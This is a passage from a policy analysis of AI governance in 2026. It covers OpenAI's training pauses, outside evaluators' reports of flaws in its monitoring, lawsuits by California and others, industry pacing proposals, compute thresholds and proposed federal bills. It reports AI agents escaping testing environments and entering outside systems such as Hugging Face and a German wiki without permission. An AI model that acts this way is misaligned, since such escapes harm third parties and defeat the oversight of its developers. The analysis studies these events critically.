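OpenAI's defenders could correctly say that voluntary testing worked for this model, and critics of audits could correctly say that the company, not the evaluators, made the decisions that mattered. The case offers little guidance about what a less worried company would do, or what OpenAI would have done if the release had been more valuable to it.

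Shelving a release also doesn't stop a developer from using the model in its own research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research staff were already using 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every working day of human labour in mid-August, around the time of the company's first pause. Delaying a product may cost the company revenue without slowing its research much.

### What outside findings did change

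The strongest evidence that outside evaluation has an effect concerns safeguards. METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI says it patched them. If it did, outsiders changed how OpenAI runs its models.

The two groups published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. OpenAI may have received them much earlier, since the review ended on 11 August. But neither the August restart nor the October one appears to have depended on an outsider's approval. An evaluator can persuade a company to fix a flaw without having any say over whether work continues in the meantime.

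Outsiders also revealed incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In early September, for instance, evidence emerged that a separate group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a new policy for disclosing such incidents, and promised to lean towards openness when unsure whether an event mattered. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Outside discoveries probably contributed to this, although OpenAI was also facing investigations by several states. More disclosure gives regulators and courts information they can act on, although it doesn't slow development.

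### Europe's unused power

None of the year's known stoppages came from a decision by the European Commission, although its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. OpenAI's account of its August pause, published two weeks after that date, does not mention the Commission.

Under the AI Act, the Commission usually has to begin by demanding documents and information from a developer, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. The request doesn't stop the developer from training or selling a model while officials read the reply. It may still lead the developer to check its own records more carefully, but outsiders would hardly be able to see that effect.

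Four months is also a short time to judge a regulator. A careful withdrawal order would need evidence that could hold up in court, and the summer's escapes happened during internal testing, where the Commission's reach is weakest. The lack of an order is therefore evidence that European law has not yet slowed development, but not that it can't.

### California's lawsuit

In the most direct legal challenge, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment with too little oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. No court has ruled on the allegations.

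Bonta bases the case on two old and general laws.

- The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

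Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53, and Bonta does not mention it in the opening pages of the complaint. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. Some of the conduct Bonta alleges sounds like a breach of SB 53, such as OpenAI's failure to follow its own internal policies.

The older laws have one clear advantage for the state because they let a judge order a company to change how it behaves, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines. Bonta wants a court order making OpenAI test and develop its models safely. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it gained through unfair competition.

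The fines in this case could be small. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns that much in about five minutes. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled, as California courts have done in some past cases. OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, and that number is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

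OpenAI responded that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure policy, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

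The first part of that answer is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta also had break-ins. But it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on OpenAI's own promises. OpenAI's reports are better evidence in its favour, though most came after the attack and can't show that its earlier promises were true.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more. Litigation could then give outsiders access that no embedded evaluator has yet negotiated, but it would take much longer, and OpenAI would have strong reasons to resist.

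The suit can't have caused the pauses, because both had ended before Bonta filed it. But his earlier investigation might have influenced some of OpenAI's later choices. His office had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on the day he sued. OpenAI must have negotiated the contracts for those assessments earlier, while it knew the state was investigating.

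### Requests to stop development

On 12 November, a group of non-profits went much further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They also rely on California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Their evidence includes the executives' own warnings about catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

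Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want a court order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. Florida sued in June and asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November.

An order of this kind would apply to training, which most AI laws don't regulate. A judge would also have to decide technical questions that experts disagree on, such as whether a model is aligned. The non-profits' case is harder to make because much of the harm they fear hasn't happened. The break-ins strengthen it because they caused actual damage, but a judge could respond by ordering better security without halting development.

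When reporters asked about the motion in the Florida case, OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without further safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, while the motion was still undecided. The pause may have been entirely sincere, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to argue in court that no order was necessary.

### Causes that can't be separated

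OpenAI attributed the August pause only partly to the Hugging Face incident. The company told reporters that the incident had underlined the urgency of the new safeguards, but that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI presented the safeguards as part of a wider tightening of standards.

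Astra played no part in the break-in, and the framework required a pause, so the internal tests could have led to one without the break-in. But OpenAI suspended some work in July, before it had the worrying results on Astra, so the break-in also mattered on its own. It seems that the break-in prompted the first restrictions and the Astra tests made them longer and stricter. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long either one alone would have stopped work.

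The effect of public pressure is even harder to measure. After the break-in, prominent safety experts signed a letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI then described its own pause as "pacing", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to build tools for coordinating this across companies and countries. OpenAI's choice of word shows that it was paying attention to the letter, but it may have borrowed the word for a decision it had already made.

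Commercial motives could have weighed for or against the pause. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its frontier research, which counts against the idea that it stopped only for show. But another public escape might have driven customers away. OpenAI had also released Astra only a month before GPT-6.1 was due, and a company with a new flagship product loses less by delaying the next one. No public evidence shows that commercial motives influenced the decision, though OpenAI would have little reason to publish such evidence if they had.

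The stoppage under the export order is the easiest to attribute to the government. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and plainly wanted people to use it, so it would not have disabled the model then without the order. In the other stoppages, it is less clear what the developer would otherwise have done.

### No visible slowdown

Published measures of capability show no sign that these events slowed progress at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (Astra), or roughly 16 points a year.

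Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, the best score would have risen by 15 or 16 points over the same 13 months. Progress was therefore at least as fast as before, though a difference of one or two points is too small to prove that it sped up.

The index couldn't have detected pauses this short. At 16 points a year, a two-week delay is worth

16 × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.6 points.

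Epoch's figure for OpenAI's older o1 model differs by 0.4 points between editions of its tables. Even if OpenAI's August pause had delayed Astra by a full two weeks, the effect would have been hard to distinguish from such a revision.

The comparison also can't reflect the September pause or OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1, because Astra's score came before both. Training that stops in August may delay a model due the following spring. The index measures what models can do, so it doesn't reflect improvements in a developer's safeguards.

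A steady trend also doesn't show what would have happened without the pauses, the export order and the threat of regulation. Suppose AI agents had begun to speed up research so much that the index would otherwise have risen by 20 points a year. A rise of 16 would then be a considerable slowdown, even though the graph would look normal. The graph would look the same if the index would have risen by 16 anyway and nothing had changed.

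Company release schedules would be better evidence. In the year's clearest public example of a developer abandoning a release date over safety, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, reportedly because of its own testing.

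## Can rules keep up with competitors and with the technology?

A rule that binds every frontier developer can remove much of the competitive pressure to cut corners, while a promise by one company can't. Keeping up with the technology is harder. If recent trends hold, by the time the first audits under the Illinois law are due, models will handle tasks about 23 times as long as they could when the governor signed it. A fixed compute threshold also stops covering a given capability within a few years.

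### Slowing down alone

Suppose five developers are about equally advanced, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 7.8%. But its customers and engineers will probably move to the other four, which may use the extra money and talent to go faster. If that raises each rival's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%, and the company has given up its business without reducing the overall risk. Stopping helps even less if the company is unusually careful. If its own risk was only 1%, the benefit disappears once each rival's risk rises from 2% to 2.25%.

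The argument depends heavily on how much extra risk rivals take when a competitor slows down, and nobody knows how much that is. It may be very little if the competitor has a large lead. A developer that is a year ahead can spend a month on safety and still have the best product. Its rivals may even slow down too, because they learn from its work. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

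Companies also share the consequences of accidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened at OpenAI, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records and California to plan stricter rules for every large developer. A company that prevents an accident therefore protects its rivals as well as itself, but this also gives each company a reason to let the others pay for the precautions.

Shared rules address the problem most directly, because a customer who leaves one developer for being slow will find that the others have to take the same precautions.

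### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used the competition argument to justify changing its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version, published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous ai development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

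Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed alone. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

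A member of Anthropic's staff defended the change in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. It points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones, although readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. One commenter recalled that an earlier description of such policies said developers would delay "if needed", and found it odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". A critic quoted in *anthropic responsible scaling policy v3 a matter of trust* said they would have felt betrayed if they had ever had any faith in the policy.

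The defender seems right that the escape clause existed. But a promise that lapses when rivals don't follow it is weakest under intense competition, when a company has the most reason to cut corners. The critics' complaint is also relevant to laws like SB 53, which require developers to follow frameworks they can rewrite. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside the RSP. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document that regulators don't rely on.

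Anthropic later slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It had also paused new frontier releases until it got better at flagging misuse. No incident had triggered the training delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up nearly half the lead.

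Anthropic's delay is evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, since the company slowed down without waiting for its rivals. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so it was not visibly holding back. Also, nobody outside Anthropic could force the company to continue the delay.

### China and models anyone can download

Governments face the same problem as companies. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals. He concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify what the others are doing.

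Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. The two countries did agree that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

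Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week safety delay would fit within that lead, but an 18-month pause would not. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger in practice, because catching up with a leading model is easier than pushing the frontier forward. If he's right, the United States would have room for more caution than Amodei suggests.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This could give American developers more time to be careful, but it also gives Beijing a reason to suspect that American proposals for a slowdown are meant to keep the US ahead.

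Open-weight models make any delay harder to sustain, because anyone can download their weights. Epoch AI estimates that they are about four months behind the leading closed models. If that gap held, a regulator who kept a closed model off the market for six months could find similar capabilities freely available after about four. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, so they would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Running a frontier model requires only a cluster of a few chips, though training one may require 10,000 to 100,000.

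In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that no bill can let everyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right for risks that arise once the weights are public. But the four-month gap might change if the leaders slowed down. Some developers train their models on the output of more capable ones, a technique called distillation, so a slower frontier could also slow progress in open models.

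### State or federal rules

A single US law could stop developers from gaining an advantage over domestic rivals by taking fewer precautions. It could also override stricter state laws, an effect known as federal pre-emption. Technology companies want one national standard because they fear having to follow different rules in different states. Critics worry that Congress will replace strong protections with weak ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) notes that senators had earlier rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1.

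The Trump administration tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. A White House framework followed in March 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out that it doesn't override any state law. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

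Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but the state could have had other reasons.

The main effort in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large developers would have needed an independent audit every six months and could have faced fines of $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could have cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

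Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. thezvi objected that the bill, as introduced, would pre-empt the states permanently while leaving enforcement to one official in the Commerce Department, so the states couldn't step in if that official chose not to act.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stay in force. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the bill may move in that direction. As of 29 November, no federal statute had overridden the state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

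A federal floor, which states could exceed, would help rules keep up because any state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. A national ceiling, which states could not exceed, could also be an improvement if it were strict, as the June draft's twice-yearly audits show. But a permanent ceiling would keep the rules based on what Congress understood about AI when it voted.

### Eighteen months in Illinois

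Illinois's governor signed the state's AI law in July 2026, and the audit requirement starts in January 2028, about 18 months later. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic and UK AISI estimated in mid-2026. The number of doublings is

18 ÷ 4 = 4.5,

and 2⁴·⁵ ≈ 23, so models would be able to complete tasks about 23 times as long. METR's usual scoring method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours in June 2026. Multiplied by 23, this becomes about 260 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time human work. If the first audit reports took until the end of 2028, the wait would be 30 months and the multiple about 180.

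The answer is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | About 23 times |
| 7 months | About 2.6 | About 6 times |

The starting point is uncertain too. Based on METR's confidence interval, which METR didn't consider robust, the 2028 horizon could fall anywhere between about three and 23 working weeks. The trend could slow if developers ran short of chips or money, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. The trend also describes software tasks that models complete half the time. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous, and it may still fail too often for anyone to trust it with important work.

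The law won't necessarily be obsolete by 2028, because developers can update their frameworks without waiting for legislators. But it will keep up only to the extent that the companies it regulates keep those frameworks current.

In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The comparison fits Illinois better than California, where SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. California also sued OpenAI under existing general laws four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Broad duties, such as not misleading the public, go out of date more slowly than lists of tests, but companies may not learn what a broad duty requires until a court decides.

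### Compute thresholds lose coverage

A compute threshold becomes outdated even if nobody tries to evade it. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would require, in two years,

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

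A developer could then build a model with that capability using about a ninth of the computation that triggers the American state laws. That would be only slightly above Europe's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a month later the computation needed would fall below that threshold too.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Computation needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
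| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 25 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | About 7 months |

Thresholds based on training computation also miss other ways to make a model more capable. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), users can let a model reason for longer, developers can use distillation to copy abilities into a cheaper model, and fine-tuning can improve a model while typically taking less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its threshold, but an extra 1% will rarely bring a model above it.

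Growing budgets have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest training run today and quadruples that each year. It will cross the 10²⁶ threshold in about 14 months, and other companies with growing budgets will follow. Some of their models may be quite ordinary by then. The threshold will therefore cover more models while missing some that were trained with less compute but have abilities that once seemed dangerous. The $500 million revenue test limits the burden on small companies, but it doesn't bring those missed models under the rules.

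How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. The largest training runs of the companies at the frontier will probably remain above a fixed threshold, so regulators can still use it to follow those companies. But it gets worse every year at keeping a particular ability out of reach, such as help with making a biological weapon.

Thresholds still have practical advantages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training computation is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. With a given training method, a developer that uses less computation gets a weaker model, but it might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable. A threshold is therefore a good way to decide which models to examine more closely, if regulators update it and can also examine dangerous models below it.

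Regulators can't keep lowering the compute threshold forever, because each reduction brings in more companies and requires officials to track smaller groups of chips. Barnett warns that computation would be nearly useless as a basis for regulation if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research.

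### Why regulators still have a chance

For now, regulators have to watch only a few frontier developers, who depend on an unusually concentrated chip industry. A few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, according to Barnett, and only a handful of companies supply the advanced memory and printing machines needed to make them. A government working with these suppliers could track new chips much more easily than it could find chips already sold. Most existing AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

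The rules of a large market can bind foreign companies too. A developer that sells a powerful model in Europe must follow the AI Act wherever its head office is, so an American or Chinese company can't legally undercut its rivals there by skipping the required safeguards. It could avoid the rules by leaving Europe, but it would lose its sales there. Control over market access gives regulators much less influence over how companies use their models internally.

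### Agreeing on a pace

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, others should pause related work as well. Amodei later set out a broader three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026.

1. Each developer admits embedded evaluators.
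2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked AI progress may go.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says pacing doesn't mean stopping training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An agreement on those terms would delay products more than research.

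The companies would also have to agree on how to measure the pace. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI has since suggested using pre-training perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (thezvi, *AI #196*). Perplexity would be easy to compare over time within one company. But many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning after pre-training, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still advance quickly.

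Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing deal as an agreement to restrict output. If the court decided that this was the deal's only purpose, the deal would be illegal however good the safety reasons were. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh the restriction's benefits against its harm to competition.

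The law firm thinks developers would be safer if they did safety research together and set their timetables independently. That might produce useful research, but it wouldn't stop them from racing.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies created their own problem by talking about slowing down instead of shared safety procedures. Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required. Any deal between AI companies that sets a low common safety standard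 could therefore break competition law too.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The Trump administration dismissed the waiver request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

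This suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would benefit from locking in their current positions. The terms of a deal would help show whether that was the aim. Limits on only the largest training runs would let smaller rivals catch up, which a cartel would not want, whereas expensive requirements for every developer would protect the leaders.

In his November essay, Amodei put more emphasis on legislation. He wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for new models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety work. If a developer trained such a model every 180 days, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of that research for half the time before the next one arrived. A 14-day wait would keep it out for about 8% of that time. Developers could still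 use older models for the research during the wait.

A legal waiting period would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan depends too heavily on the regulator and would let established companies write the rules. Congress would also have to pass the waiting period. In September, Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time", but without an antitrust waiver, any standards that limited the pace of development could get them sued.

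## Would stronger powers work better?

Stronger powers would address the main weakness of current American law by making it harder for developers to ignore a bad finding, but they would not make the findings much more reliable. Drug regulation shows that a government can slow an industry considerably by making companies prove their products are safe and effective before selling them, but the main House bills on frontier AI would require much less.

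### Licensed verifiers

A developer can follow its safety framework even if the framework is inadequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address this problem. Its strictest rules would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first.

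Each verifier would propose its own testing methods, so Congress wouldn't have to write the tests. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if the technology made its methods obsolete. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because of this flexibility.

But the standard is looser than it sounds, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $40 trillion. A model with a 1% chance of causing one has an expected cost of $400 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $500 billion. With expected benefits of $5 trillion, a model could pass even with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The bill sets no maximum probability, and a developer that expects its model to cure major diseases can easily claim enormous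 benefits.

A failing verdict wouldn't stop anything by itself either. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether that is good enough. The bill sets fines for withholding access or missing these reports, but not for inadequate safeguards, although the department could require some repairs by regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers would still decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. Even Fathom (2026), which champions licensed verification, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

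Developers would also still choose and pay their verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat did. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would leave a lenient verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them. As training became more efficient, some dangerous models would fall below the thresholds, and officials couldn't lower them without a new law.

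### The emergency power

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors added this power after their June draft, which gave no federal agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

A first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could challenge it in court during that time only on constitutional grounds. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it while the danger lasted. A company that disobeyed would risk a fine of $10 million a day, which is about 9% of daily revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably deter executives more than the fine.

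How often a secretary could use this power depends on the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, which is ambiguous. The risk must be "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. This could cover any model already dangerous enough to pose that chance, or only one that is about to cause a disaster. A court would probably have to decide which.

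The bill would also take some power away from federal officials, including the president. Emergency orders would become their only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have prevented the export order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June, depending on the reasons officials gave for it. A developer would also get written reasons and a hearing.

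LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors and dates the bill to 23 July. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Unless Congress passes the current bill before adjourning in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

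### Review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican, Mike Lawler, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release and after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

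Under stronger powers, the developer could no longer choose its reviewer or ignore the findings. But a review before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

It also wouldn't slow the frontier much. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 180 days and each review takes 60 days. The public would get each model 60 days later, but new models would still arrive 180 days apart, and the developer could use each one internally during the review. Gottheimer himself says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that his plan "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

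If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. With six developers each submitting four models a year, the agency would be running two reviews at a time on average if each took 30 days, and four if each took 60. A large agency could manage that, but developers also make many substantial changes to existing models. An administration that disliked the law could defeat it by understaffing the review team.

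Other members of Congress have proposed different agencies and powers. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require AI models to undergo testing by the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have a clear power to shut down rogue models (Rep. Lieu's office, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*).

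### How drug approval slowed an industry

American drug law once had the same weakness as Gottheimer's deadline. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. In September 1960 the manufacturer Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

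Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States. Most of the American victims' mothers got the drug before approval, because Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors in the name of research. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Companies also had to notify the agency before testing a drug on people, and the agency could stop the trial.

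| Rule | Who has to act | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 to 1962 | FDA, within 60 days unless extended | The company could sell the drug |
| Drug law since 1962 | FDA, by approving the drug | The drug stays off the market |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, within 30 or 60 days | The developer may release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Development, use and release continue |

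The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. Some of that decline would probably have happened without the law. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, where the law didn't apply.

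The delay harmed patients, since some useful heart drugs reached Americans years after they reached the British. But the new standard also removed a lot of useless medicine. When the FDA had experts review about 3,400 products it had approved before 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Congress later let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved during the 1990s. Critics worry that the fees make the agency dependent on the industry.

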